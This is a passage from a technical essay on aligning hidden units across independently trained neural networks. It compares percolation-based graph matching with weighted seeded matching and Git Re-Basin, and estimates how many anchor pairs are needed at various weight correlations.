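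This problem is related to permutation symmetry. *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (2023) studies the relabellings of a network's nodes that preserve which nodes are connected. According to *CrossGMN* (2026), in a fully connected network these are exactly the reorderings of the hidden units. All hidden units in a layer therefore have the same pattern of connections and differ only in the sizes of their weights.

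The second premise is therefore half right. A dense network doesn't come with a graph that percolation can use, but one can make such a graph from the numbers it contains. One can also compare the full weights without making a graph. A good rule for drawing edges must not depend on the order of the units, should leave most pairs of units unconnected, and has to draw mostly the same edges between counterparts in both networks.

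### Keeping only the strongest weights

The simplest rule is to keep the largest weights as edges and ignore the rest. Reordering the units doesn't change which weights are kept, but the units must have comparable scales. Otherwise, the rescaling that ReLU allows could give a unit far too many incoming edges. One remedy is to rescale each unit's incoming weights to the same total size and scale its outgoing weights by the inverse factor.

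How well this works depends on the weight correlation $\rho$, the correlation between the weight joining two units in one network and the weight joining their counterparts in the other. The calculation below assumes that each network has 3,072 units left to match, the number in one feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. It also assumes that every two units have a weight between them, as in the random graph model where any two nodes may share an edge. The weights are Gaussian, $\rho$ is 0.5, and only the largest 1% of weights in each network become edges.

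Each unit then has about 31 edges. If a weight is in the top 1% in one network, the corresponding weight has about a 13% chance of being in the top 1% in the other. A correct matched pair therefore gives a mark to a true pair with probability

$$q \approx 0.01 \times 0.13 = 0.0013,$$

and to a wrong pair with probability $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$. A true pair is 13 times as likely to get the mark, compared with 500 times in the sparse random graph that Yartseva and Grossglauser simulated.

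With $r = 2$, the formula for the critical anchor number gives about 96. (The formula assumes that marks are still rare at the bottleneck. Without that assumption, the number is about 120.) But after the algorithm has used 96 anchors, about 430 wrong pairs and about 22 true ones have two marks. About 95% of the pairs that qualify are wrong, so the matching would spread errors from the start.

Raising $r$ doesn't solve the problem. With $r = 3$, the process needs roughly 570 anchors, and wrong pairs with three marks still outnumber true ones by more than two to one. Raising it further doesn't help because true partners share only about four edges, so many could never collect four marks.

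The cut-off involves a trade-off, as the next table shows for the same 3,072 units.

| $\rho$ | Weights kept | Kept edges that agree | Edges that true partners share | True pair's advantage per mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 32% | 100 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 13% | 4 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5% | 0.2 | 54 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 54% | 17 | 54 |

Keeping fewer weights makes each mark more informative but leaves true pairs with very few marks. A higher correlation makes each mark more informative and also gives true pairs more marks. At $\rho = 0.9$, percolation with $r = 3$ would need about 50 anchors, and among pairs with three marks, there would be only about one wrong pair for every 40 true ones.

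The result also depends on the Gaussian assumption, because the most extreme values of two Gaussian quantities with a correlation of 0.5 coincide fairly rarely. The top 1% of connections would agree more often than in this example if training makes the strongest connections more alike than the rest, and less often if the strongest connections arise by chance in one run.

### The rotating residual stream

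In a transformer, it is harder to say which weights join which units, because the neurons of one layer affect those of the next through the residual stream. This is a running vector that the model keeps for each token. Each attention or feed-forward block takes this vector as input and adds its output back to it.

One might treat each coordinate of the stream as a unit and each weight into or out of it as an edge. But one can rotate the stream as well as permute it. Take a block with input weights $W_{\text{in}}$ and output weights $W_{\text{out}}$, let $Q$ be any rotation matrix, and set

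$$\tilde x = Qx, \qquad \tilde W_{\text{in}} = W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}, \qquad \tilde W_{\text{out}} = QW_{\text{out}}.$$

Since $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity matrix, $\tilde W_{\text{in}}\tilde x = W_{\text{in}}x$. So the neurons inside the block keep the same activations, and the block adds a rotated version of its old output to the rotated stream. As *ARO* (2026) explains, the whole model computes the same function as long as every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it gets the same rotation.

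Most transformers also rescale the stream before each block uses it. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by a constant. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so rotating before or after this step gives the same result.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, neuron A adds its activation times $(2, 0)$ to it, and a later neuron B reads it with weights $(1, 1)$. A has one edge, to the first coordinate, and B has edges to both. If we rotate the stream by 45 degrees, A's output weights become $(\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$ and B's input weights become $(0, \sqrt2)$. Now A has two edges and B has one, although the model still computes the same function. Whether a neuron has an edge to a coordinate therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

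The rotation doesn't change the dot product of the two weight vectors. It is $2 \cdot 1 + 0 \cdot 1 = 2$ before the rotation and $\sqrt2 \cdot 0 + \sqrt2 \cdot \sqrt2 = 2$ afterwards. This product measures how strongly A's activation feeds directly into B. A rotation can't mix the neurons, because the non-linear function acts on each one separately. The graph can therefore use neurons as nodes and these products as edge weights, and leave out the coordinates.

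GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, which form 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer and give about 620 million products between feed-forward neurons. These are easy to compute, but almost none are zero, so this graph is also dense and needs a cut-off. It also covers only direct influence, so it leaves out any effect A has on B through an attention block that moves information between tokens.

After rescaling its input, a normalisation layer usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. Changing the gains and compensating in the next input weights alters the plain product of output and input weights without changing what the model does. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that RMSNorm's gains can be absorbed into the input weights that follow. Doing this before taking the products removes the ambiguity.

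LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of all coordinates. This singles out the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, so an arbitrary rotation can change the function. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives the standard solution, which is to rewrite LayerNorm as a subtraction followed by RMSNorm and to absorb the subtraction into the neighbouring weights.

The division by the stream's length remains, and the length varies between inputs and layers. Everything a block reads at one moment is divided by the same number, so one can compare the products of different earlier neurons with the same later neuron. Products that involve different later layers are not directly comparable, so a single cut-off for the whole model could favour some layers over others.

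### Shared tokens as ready-made anchors

If two language models use the same vocabulary, their tokens are already matched. Each token has an embedding, a vector that the model places in the residual stream when it reads the token. The dot product of this embedding and a neuron's input weights measures how strongly the token directly activates the neuron. The dot product of the neuron's output weights and the weights for predicting a token measures how much the neuron raises that token's score. Rotating the residual stream changes neither product, and the two products connect each neuron to thousands of nodes whose counterparts in the other model are already known.

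That would be a great advantage if counterpart neurons had similar connections to the tokens. The available measurements are not encouraging, though they cover whole layers rather than single neurons. *HuRef*, a method for identifying which base model a language model comes from, uses products of this kind. For a feed-forward layer, it multiplies the embeddings, the input weights, the output weights and the embeddings again. This gives one number for each pair of tokens, summed over all the neurons in the layer, so the order of the neurons doesn't matter.

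Zhu and colleagues computed these tables for Llama 2 7B and several other models of the same architecture. For two models fine-tuned from Llama 2, the similarity of the feed-forward tables was at least 0.99, where 1 means identical. For three models from separate training runs, it was between 0.006 and 0.04. The similarity of the attention-layer tables was at most about 0.13.

This doesn't rule out matching neurons, because a few neurons with close counterparts could be obscured in a sum over thousands of others, and layers with the same number may play different roles in the two models. But it is a bad sign for any method that expects independently trained models to have similar weights between tokens throughout.

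Zhu and colleagues also showed why the gains matter. They rotated Llama 2, changed its gains, and adjusted the weights to compensate, so that the outputs stayed the same. The similarity between the original model and the altered copy fell to about 0.1, no higher than for some unrelated models. According to their formulas, absorbing the gains first would make the products agree again.

### Correlated units and similar feature directions

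One can also build a graph from activations. Run many inputs through one network, calculate the correlation between the activations of every two units, and connect the units whose correlation is high. Then do the same for the other network. Neither reordering the units nor rescaling their activations affects the correlations. (If a change flips a unit's sign, one can use absolute values.)

The main advantage of a correlation graph is that the two networks don't need to process the same inputs, only inputs of a similar kind, because each correlation is between two units in the same network. With shared inputs, one could compare units across the networks directly.

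A drawback of correlation graphs is that correlated units tend to form clusters. If units a and b have a correlation of 0.9, and so do b and c, then a and c must have a correlation of at least 0.62. The neighbours of a unit are therefore often neighbours of each other. This clustering is likely to cause percolation to make the same kind of errors as the tightly connected groups did in Babayov's tests, and a very clustered graph may also have long distances between its parts.

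For SAE features, one can build the graph from directions instead of activations, joining two features of the same SAE with an edge if the angle between their directions is small. One can compare the pattern of angles within each model between models, even though the directions themselves aren't comparable. Rotating the residual stream or reordering the features leaves all these angles unchanged.

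Such a graph can be sparse without an extreme cut-off. In a space with 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.04$, so a cosine of 0.3 is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But the graph still connects nearby points, like the graph of points scattered over a square, on which percolation failed. Percolation may still work here, because a space with hundreds of dimensions leaves much more room for short routes than a square does.

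The graph also requires SAEs to find the same features each time. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared SAEs from separate training runs on the activations of the same model. Across several models, layers and SAE sizes, a large set of features reappeared and a smaller but significant set didn't. The stable set mostly disappeared in a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which suggests that stable features reflect something the model has learned. Plausible automatic descriptions were not enough to distinguish the trained model from the random one, because the random model's features could also score highly on them.

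Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same language model would give somewhat different nodes, and when a node is missing, so are all its edges. Edges between stable features, meaning those that recur across SAEs, are the best candidates for a graph. Training several SAEs on each model before matching the two models can identify these features.

### Attribution graphs

Correlations and angles measure resemblance, not influence. An attribution graph records how features affect each other while a model processes a particular prompt. Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, define the edge from feature $i$ to feature $j$ in the next layer as

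$$A_{i \to j} = \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial f_i} \cdot f_i,$$

where $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the features' activations. For example, if $f_i$ is 2, and raising it by 0.1 would raise $f_j$ by 0.03, the derivative is 0.3 and the edge has a strength of 0.6. If feature $i$ is inactive on the prompt, all its outgoing edges are zero. This makes the graph much sparser than a table of weights, and reordering the features doesn't change it.

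However, each prompt gives a different graph. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, used about 2.5 million features for Google's model Gemma 2 2B. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reproduces the computations of the feed-forward layers. The graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" had 1,182 features, or about 0.05% of the total. Matching most features would require combining the graphs of a very large number of prompts. The method also treats the model's attention as fixed, so it omits any influence that works by changing where the model attends.

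Getting clean results requires a separate graph of transcoder features for each prompt, according to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). One set of edges that holds for all inputs would be easier to calculate, but the paper reports that such "global weights" are quite noisy.

Within one model, the parts selected for graphs of this kind vary much more across examples when they are individual neurons than when they are larger components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the parts of five language models that mattered most on each of 1,000 examples per task, across six tasks. When the parts were whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, those that recurred in at least half the examples made up 78 to 89% of a typical example's selection, depending on the attribution method. For individual neurons,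 the figure was about 4%.

The choice of method also made a big difference. Of the neurons that either of Li and Subramani's two methods selected for the same task, both methods selected only 16%. Even for whole heads and blocks, the overlap was 23%. Two attribution graphs should therefore at least come from the same method and the same prompts.

Whole heads and blocks recur more reliably but are poor units for matching. Li and Subramani found that different tasks mostly used the same ones, so they are hard to tell apart by the tasks they contribute to. Individual neurons are much more specific, but they vary too much between examples for percolation, which needs units whose connections are both distinctive and repeatable.

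Repeating the same search can also give different edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five sizes of the language model Pythia. A circuit is a small subgraph sufficient for a task, which here was copying a token from earlier in a sequence. Circuits with different structures performed the same computation, including circuits from repeated searches with tokens of similar frequency. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

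If the search picks one of several equivalent routes through a model, many of the graph's edges are accidental and will lower the edge retention $s$ between two models. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the edges that most runs select. Their nodes were whole heads and blocks, so it isn't clear how well this would work for thousands of neurons or features.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. They compared the groups of connections selected in a model with ordinary weights and in one with 75% of its weights set to zero. The groups overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance.

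Selected attention heads seemed to agree much better, but the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equal scores at random instead of by a fixed rule. The same problem could easily occur when building graphs for matching. If many candidate edges have equal strengths and the software always keeps those with the lowest index, two graphs can agree because of the indexing rather than any similarity between the networks.

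Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, where they trained a mapping from the heads and blocks that matter in a small model to those that matter in a larger one. When they mapped from Llama 3 1B to Llama 3 3B, the predicted circuits preserved the larger model's behaviour about as well as circuits found directly in that model, even on tasks not used to train the mapping. The results were weaker for models further apart in size and much weaker for the Qwen 2.5 family.

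The mapping assigns a strength to every pairing of the 528 heads and blocks in one model with the 700 in the other. It uses the importance of each part, not the edges between parts. It therefore shows that related models share some coarse organisation, but it doesn't show that their individual neurons have matching neighbourhoods.

### Networks trained to have few connections

The remaining option is to train sparse networks. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the points where blocks read from or write to single coordinates of the residual stream. The edges are the nonzero weights. Reordering the units preserves these edges, and no further cut-off is needed.

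Sparsity also removes most of the freedom to rotate the stream. In the two-dimensional example, rotating the output weights $(2, 0)$ by 45 degrees turned a zero into a non-zero weight. A general rotation would do this throughout the model and destroy its sparsity. One can still reorder the stream's coordinates but not mix them freely, so it makes sense to treat them as units. Gao and colleagues chose RMSNorm over LayerNorm so that zero would keep its special meaning, and they absorbed the gains into the other weights.

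The resulting graphs can be very simple. To close a quoted string in Python, a model has to use the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One model does this with a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges. The circuit's four main parts, two neurons and two attention channels, have only 41 edges to the rest of the network. Six channels of a circuit that counts nested brackets, by contrast, have 283 edges in total.

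In a graph this sparse, marks would be strong evidence that a pair is correct. Suppose, for illustration, that each network has 10,000 nodes with ten edges each. If 90% of the edges agree between counterparts, percolation with $r = 2$ needs about 60 anchors. If half of them agree, it needs about 200, and true pairs with two marks still greatly outnumber wrong ones. In the example with 3,072 dense units, where only 13% of the edges agreed, wrong pairs far outnumbered true ones.

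So the outcome depends on whether two sparse training runs arrive at similar connections. Sparse training makes $p$ small but doesn't guarantee a large $s$. There may be many equally good ways to choose one weight in 1,000, and a concept stored in one neuron in one run may be spread over three in another. One could measure this with fairly little compute by training two small sparse models and comparing the edges around a few units that researchers have already identified in both.

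For large models, the main obstacle is the computing power required. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models with the same abilities, and they don't expect sparse models ever to reach the level of the leading models.

They also tried training a sparse model as a stand-in for an existing dense one. At each layer, a pair of learned maps called a bridge translates activations between the two models. In two early tests, changing a single channel of the sparse model and translating the change had the intended kind of effect on the dense model, although the effect was weaker in one case. In principle, one could build a stand-in for each of two dense models and match the stand-ins by percolation. Since each bridge works much like an SAE, this would match learned directions in the dense models rather than individual neurons.

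## Scoring pairs by weights instead of counted neighbours

Most trained networks are dense, and keeping only their strongest weights discards much of the evidence. In the example with 3,072 units and $\rho = 0.5$, the largest 1% of weights were not enough to tell true pairs from wrong ones. One can instead keep all the weights in both networks and compare those between each unit and the anchors.

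### A weighted version of the mark count

This example reuses the small network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. It adds a second trained network of the same shape, with hidden units p, q and r. The second network's weights are invented.

| Unit | Weight from input 1 | Weight from input 2 | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
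| p | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| q | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| r | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The inputs and the output mean the same thing in both networks, so they can serve as three anchors. To score a candidate pair, multiply the two units' weights at each anchor and add up the products. For 1–q, this gives $1\cdot1 + 2\cdot2 + 2\cdot3 = 11$. The full set of scores is:

| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 11 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | −2 | −5 |
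| 3 | −6 | 6 | 4 |

The one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, 24, is 1–q, 2–p and 3–r. Counting marks could not have distinguished the candidates, because every hidden unit connects to all three anchors and all nine candidate pairs would have three marks. The weighted score also includes evidence against a pair. For example, units 1 and p have weights of opposite sign at two of the three anchors, so their score is negative.

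Unit 3 scores higher with q than with r, but only because q has larger weights. Dividing each score by the lengths of the two weight vectors gives their cosine similarity, 0.94 for 3–r and 0.65 for 3–q. This removes differences in overall size but doesn't undo the rescaling that ReLU allows, so one still has to bring the units to a common scale first.

For a general formula, let $A$ and $B$ be the symmetric tables of weights between the nodes of each network. Let $X$ be a table with a 1 for each anchor pair and zeros elsewhere. The score of the pair $(i, j)$ is then

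$$\sum_{k,k'} A_{ik}\,X_{kk'}\,B_{k'j} = (AXB)_{ij}.$$

If the entries of $A$ and $B$ are all 0 or 1, a product is 1 exactly when $i$ neighbours the anchor in one graph and $j$ neighbours its partner in the other. This is the definition of a mark, so each entry of $AXB$ is the number of marks for that pair. In the six-node percolation example, with a–A and b–B as anchors, the entries for c–C and c–D are 2 and 1, as before.

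### Repeating the score and the assignment

*Seeded graph matching for the correlated Gaussian Wigner model* (Araya, Braun and Tyagi, 2023) analyses the projected power method, an algorithm based on this score. The method starts with a complete pairing of the $n$ nodes, but only some of the pairs need to be right.

1. Compute $AXB$ for the current pairing $X$.
2. Match the pair with the highest score, cross out its row and column, and continue with the highest remaining score until every node has a partner.
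3. Use the result as the new $X$ and start again.

Each entry of the table $AXB$ gives, up to a factor of two, the rate at which the total agreement between the two graphs would rise if that pair had more weight in $X$. Each round therefore replaces the quadratic assignment problem with a linear one based on the current guess. Step 2 is a quick substitute for the Hungarian algorithm. Unlike in percolation, no match is permanent, so a pair that looked good early can be dropped once there is more evidence.

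A rough calculation shows how many correct pairs this needs. Suppose the weights are Gaussian with variance 1 and the researcher knows that all $m$ anchors are right. Each product then averages $\rho$ for a true pair and zero for a wrong one, so a true pair scores about $m\rho$. Wrong pairs have scores scattered around zero with a standard deviation of $\sqrt m$, and the highest of $n$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2m\ln n}$. The true pair usually wins if

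$$m > \frac{2\ln n}{\rho^2}.$$

Now suppose that $k$ pairs in a complete pairing are right but nobody knows which. The true pair's score averages only $k\rho$, while all $n$ products add noise. The condition becomes

$$k > \frac{\sqrt{2n\ln n}}{\rho}.$$

For 3,072 units and $\rho = 0.5$, that means 64 anchors known to be correct, or about 440 unidentified correct pairs among 3,072. Fewer are needed when the correct pairs are known because the other pairs, which add noise, can be left out.

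Theorems confirm both growth rates. Araya and colleagues prove that a number of correct pairs proportional to $\sqrt{n\log n}$ is enough for one round to match every node correctly with probability at least $1 - 1/n$. Lyzinski, Fishkind and Priebe (2013), in *Seeded Graph Matching for Correlated Erdős-Rényi Graphs*, use known anchors to match dense graphs with 0/1 edges. They solve a linear assignment problem on the number of anchors that two nodes share, which is the same score. If the edge density and the correlation between the graphs stay away from 0 and 1 as the graphs grow, a number of anchors proportional to $\log n$ is enough to match every node. If the multiple of $\log n$ is too small, the expected number of wrong pairings that fit the anchors better than the true one grows without limit.

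This works in dense graphs because the assignment compares counts instead of accepting a pair once it reaches a small fixed number of marks. If half of all possible edges exist and the two graphs have a correlation of 0.5, true partners share about 75 of 200 anchors and other pairs share about 50, so both would pass a threshold of two or three marks. Among 3,072 wrong candidates, the highest count is typically about 71, still below the true partner's count of about 75.

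However, the theorem of Araya and colleagues is of little use for networks of realistic size. With its actual constants, it would require about 15,000 correct pairs for 3,072 units at $\rho = 0.5$. It also assumes that the starting pairing doesn't depend on the two graphs, which is doubtful if a researcher finds the anchors by studying the networks. A second theorem covers any starting pairing, even one that an adversary has chosen, but at $\rho = 0.5$ it allows only about one wrong pair in 8,300.

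The method did much better in simulations. With 800 nodes, it recovered the full matching from a random pairing with 80 correct pairs at correlations down to about 0.6. The estimate above gives about 170 correct pairs for a single round. Araya and colleagues also tried reducing the dense tables to sparse ones before matching. This made little difference when the noise was low and the starting pairing was good, but the full weights gave better results with more noise or fewer correct pairs.

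### Git Re-Basin

Researchers who merge neural networks arrived at the same score separately. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, wanted to combine two independently trained networks by averaging their weights. This normally ruins both, because the averages mix weights of unrelated units. Their weight matching method first reorders the second network's units, one layer at a time, by solving a linear assignment problem. The score for pairing unit $i$ of the first network with unit $j$ of the second is

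$$\sum_{k} a_{ik}\,b_{jk'} + \sum_{u} a_{ui}\,b_{u'j}.$$

$a_{ik}$ is the weight from unit $k$ to unit $i$ in the first network, $b$ denotes weights in the second network, and a prime marks a unit's current partner in the second network. The first sum runs over the units in the layer below, and the second over those in the layer above. For a layered network, the two sums together are $AXB$, with the neighbouring layers as anchors. The algorithm updates one layer at a time, in random order, and stops when nothing changes.

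In 2022, Ainsworth and colleagues reported that weight matching took three seconds for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units and 33 seconds for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. After matching two very wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, they found that the error didn't rise anywhere on the straight line between the two sets of weights. They believed this to be the first such result for independently trained ResNets. On ImageNet, the average of two matched ResNet50 models classified 51% of images correctly. A single ResNet50 usually reaches roughly 76%, but an earlier matching method had reached only 1.4%. Weight matching failed for narrow networks, for networks early in training, and for some combinations of architecture, dataset and learning rate.

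Ainsworth and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal weight matching for every pair of networks. They do this by rewriting the quadratic assignment problem as a weight matching problem. Matching networks with two hidden layers requires choosing two orders, $P$ and $Q$, for the rows and columns of the weight matrix between those layers. Adding a large number to the diagonal of one network's matrix and subtracting it from the diagonal of the other's makes every solution with $P \neq Q$ worse than every solution with $P = Q$. The task is then to find a single order, which is the quadratic assignment problem.

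Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed by hand two networks that no reordering of units can align. Each has two hidden layers of two units and recognises points with $x_1 < 0$ and $x_2 > 0$. One network tests $x_2$ in its first layer and $x_1$ in its second, and the other does the reverse. Both classify every point correctly, but the units that perform the same test are in different layers, so layer-by-layer matching can't pair them. The researchers take this as evidence that successful alignment depends on how training shapes networks, not on the architecture alone.

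### Inputs and outputs as free anchors

The inputs and outputs of both networks already have labels, so weight matching can use them as anchors without anyone having to verify them. With one hidden layer, these labels make the whole problem linear. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) uses this to align the hidden units of classifiers from several training runs. Each hidden unit has 2,822 weights to labelled inputs and outputs in a network with 1,024 hidden units, and 773 in one with 256. By the estimate $m > 2\ln n/\rho^2$, these are enough anchors to identify a typical unit if $\rho$ is above about 0.07 in the larger network and 0.12 in the smaller one.

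In deeper networks, some layers have too few labelled weights to identify their units. In a network that classifies 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, each unit in a first hidden layer of 512 has 784 labelled incoming weights, which is enough if $\rho$ is above about 0.13. A unit in the last hidden layer has only ten labelled weights, one for each digit, which is too few to distinguish 512 units at any correlation. Convolutional networks have few labelled weights at either end. A first-layer filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27, so identifying one of 512 filters would require a correlation of nearly 0.7.

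A middle layer has no labelled weights, so its units can only be compared through the pairings of the layers next to it, which may be wrong. Suppose each layer has 512 units, $\rho$ is 0.36, and the layer below has a complete pairing of unknown quality. A typical unit in the middle layer then scores highest with its counterpart only if at least about 220 of those 512 pairs are right. If a researcher uses only verified pairs, about 96 are enough.

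Hidden anchors are most useful in the middle of deep networks, and wherever the labelled ends are too narrow or too weakly correlated to start the matching. Each anchor only helps the layers directly above and below, since units in the same layer have no weights between them. An anchor gives more evidence in convolutional layers, because a 3 by 3 filter has nine weights for each pair of channels and so gives nine products to compare. But even 96 anchors would be almost a fifth of a layer, far more than the handful that can start percolation in a favourable sparse graph.

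It also matters that the score uses both incoming and outgoing weights, as Ainsworth and colleagues show with two networks that should return their input unchanged. Each has two units in its first hidden layer, with nearly identical incoming weights. In one network, only the first unit's signal reaches the output, and in the other, only the second's does. Matching by incoming weights alone relies on a negligible difference and pairs the units the wrong way round, so the averaged network returns half its input. Including the outgoing weights, which identify the unit in use, gives almost exactly the right output.

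### When early mistakes spread

Git Re-Basin starts by pairing units with the same index, which is an arbitrary choice for independently trained networks. If it visits a middle layer first, the scores there are mostly noise, yet it still matches every unit. Repeated passes can correct much of the resulting error. When Ainsworth and colleagues allowed only one pass over the layers of ResNet50, the accuracy of the merged network fell from 51% to about 7%.

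Repetition doesn't always help enough, because wrong pairs in one layer can support wrong pairs in the next. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi, 2026) studies this in neural radiance fields, which are networks that store a three-dimensional scene in their weights. When the second network was a shuffled copy of the first, weight matching recovered every pair. It did much worse on networks trained separately on the same scene. Averaging the matched networks produced images with a signal-to-noise ratio of 11.1 decibels, compared with 6.2 without alignment.

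Their own method works through the layers from input to output and delays settling on a one-to-one pairing. It first blends each layer's strict pairing with the underlying scores, so that several candidates still count when their scores are close. It then reduces the share of the scores in stages until only a one-to-one pairing remains, and finishes with ordinary weight matching. This raised the ratio to 14.4 decibels, which means the squared error fell by more than half. Running weight matching alone from input to output gave 10.6 decibels, so the improvement didn't come from the order of the layers.

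A better starting point can have the same effect. In *Equivariant Deep Weight Space Alignment*, Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023) trained a separate network to predict how the units of two networks match. Other alignment methods found better solutions, and in less time, when they started from its predictions. Verified anchors could also serve as a starting point, although none of these experiments tried this.

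In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) examined which weights the method relies on. Removing the smallest weights before matching made no difference, while removing the same number at random made the alignment worse. Most of the usable evidence is therefore in the large weights, so sparse graphs built from the strongest connections may agree better between networks than was assumed in the Gaussian calculation for thresholded weights.

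In the same experiments, Sharma and colleagues gradually removed the small weights of two trained networks, retraining them at each stage. Weight matching failed to find a good alignment between the resulting sparse networks, even though the pairing found for the original dense networks still worked on the sparse ones. In a related test, they applied one network's pattern of remaining connections to the other after reordering its units. The second network trained to full accuracy with as few as 7% of its weights. Both networks can therefore use the same sparse pattern, but they may not arrive at it independently.

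Almost all of these studies judge an alignment by how well the merged network performs, which is weak evidence that the individual pairs are right. In *Mode Combinability*, Csiszárik, Kiss and colleagues (2023) aligned two image classifiers and then scrambled pairs, starting with those whose activations were least correlated. In four layers, they could give every unit a wrong partner and the merged network still performed well. In the others, performance declined only mildly until about half the pairs were wrong. Good performance from the merged network is therefore not enough for a researcher who wants to carry a unit's label from one network to another.

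### How many anchors a given correlation requires

This calculation repeats the earlier one for 3,072 units, again with independent Gaussian weights and $\rho = 0.5$, but keeps all the weights. The matching scores each pair of units by the cosine between their vectors of weights to the anchors. It accepts a pair only if the cosine is above a cut-off, set so that about one of the 9.4 million wrong pairs passes by chance.

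| Anchors | Cut-off for the cosine | True pairs above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.78 | 15 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 1,700 |

Ten anchors almost never produce a new pair. Twenty produce one or two, along with about one mistake, so the matching may well stall. With 30, the new pairs raise the number of anchors to about 45, which is enough to find more than 100 other pairs, and the matching keeps growing. Sustained growth therefore starts between 20 and 30 anchors. Percolation on the largest 1% of weights failed even with about 100 anchors.

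It is unclear whether 0.5 is a realistic correlation, because there seems to be no direct measurement of $\rho$ between independently trained networks. The closest figures come from *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2024), which measured the distance between the weights of two networks before and after alignment. The best reordering found reduced this distance by only 7 to 20%, even where the merged network worked well.

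One can turn these distances into rough correlations. If two lists of weights have the same length $L$ as vectors and a correlation of $\rho$ around zero, the squared distance between them is $2L^2(1-\rho)$. Assuming that the weights are uncorrelated before alignment, this gives

$$\rho \approx 1 - \left(\frac{\text{distance after alignment}}{\text{distance before alignment}}\right)^2.$$

For a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, the distance fell from 81.2 to 64.8, so $\rho$ is about 0.36. A similar network trained on pictures of clothing gives 0.33. For the convolutional networks VGG11 and ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, $\rho$ is only about 0.13.

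The next table applies such values to 3,072 units under the same assumptions. The middle column gives the number of anchors at which matching with the strict cut-off should begin to spread through the network. The last column gives $2\ln n/\rho^2$, the number of anchors at which a typical unit already scores higher with its counterpart than with any other unit.

| $\rho$ | Anchors needed for growth | Anchors needed to match a typical unit directly |
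|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 to 30 | 64 |
| 0.36 | 40 to 50 | 120 |
| 0.13 | about 600 | 950 |
| 0.1 | about 1,300 | 1,600 |

At high correlations, a few dozen anchors could be enough, and letting the matching grow reduces the number needed by more than half. At low correlations, growth reduces it much less because each new pair adds so little evidence. Verifying 1,300 pairs by hand would already be a large part of the work.

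A correlation of 0.1 is also close to a fundamental limit. Araya and colleagues cite a proof that, without anchors, no method can recover even part of the matching between two large Gaussian graphs if $\rho^2$ is below about $4\ln n/n$, however much computing power it uses. For 3,072 nodes, the limit is $\rho \approx 0.10$.

The estimates of $\rho$ could be too high or too low. Weight matching searches for the order of units with the smallest distance, so chance similarities can raise the estimate. The best order would produce a correlation of up to about 0.14 between fully connected networks with unrelated weights and 512 units per layer, and about 0.05 for convolutional layers of that width with 3 by 3 filters. Any wrongly paired units lower the average, so the correlation between true counterparts may be higher than estimated.

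A single average also doesn't show where the agreement lies. Ito and colleagues broke each weight matrix down into its singular vectors, the directions in which a layer stretches its input by different amounts. The alignment mainly brought together the directions that are stretched most, which have the most influence on what the network computes. This fits with Sharma and colleagues' finding about large weights, so some units may be much easier to match than we would expect from the average. But it also breaks the assumption that the weights are independent. If much of the agreement lies in a few shared directions, many anchors repeat the same evidence, and the table would understate how many anchors are needed.

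Measuring $\rho$ directly could settle much of this. One would identify counterparts without using the weights, for example by their activations on the same inputs, and then compare the weights of corresponding connections. Doing this separately for large and small weights would also show whether the strongest connections are reliable enough for percolation.

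## Whether a unit has a counterpart in the other network

The thresholds calculated so far assume that every unit has a counterpart. This may not be true of two trained networks, and a method that pairs every unit will give those without a counterpart a wrong partner.

### One counterpart, none, several or a shared subspace

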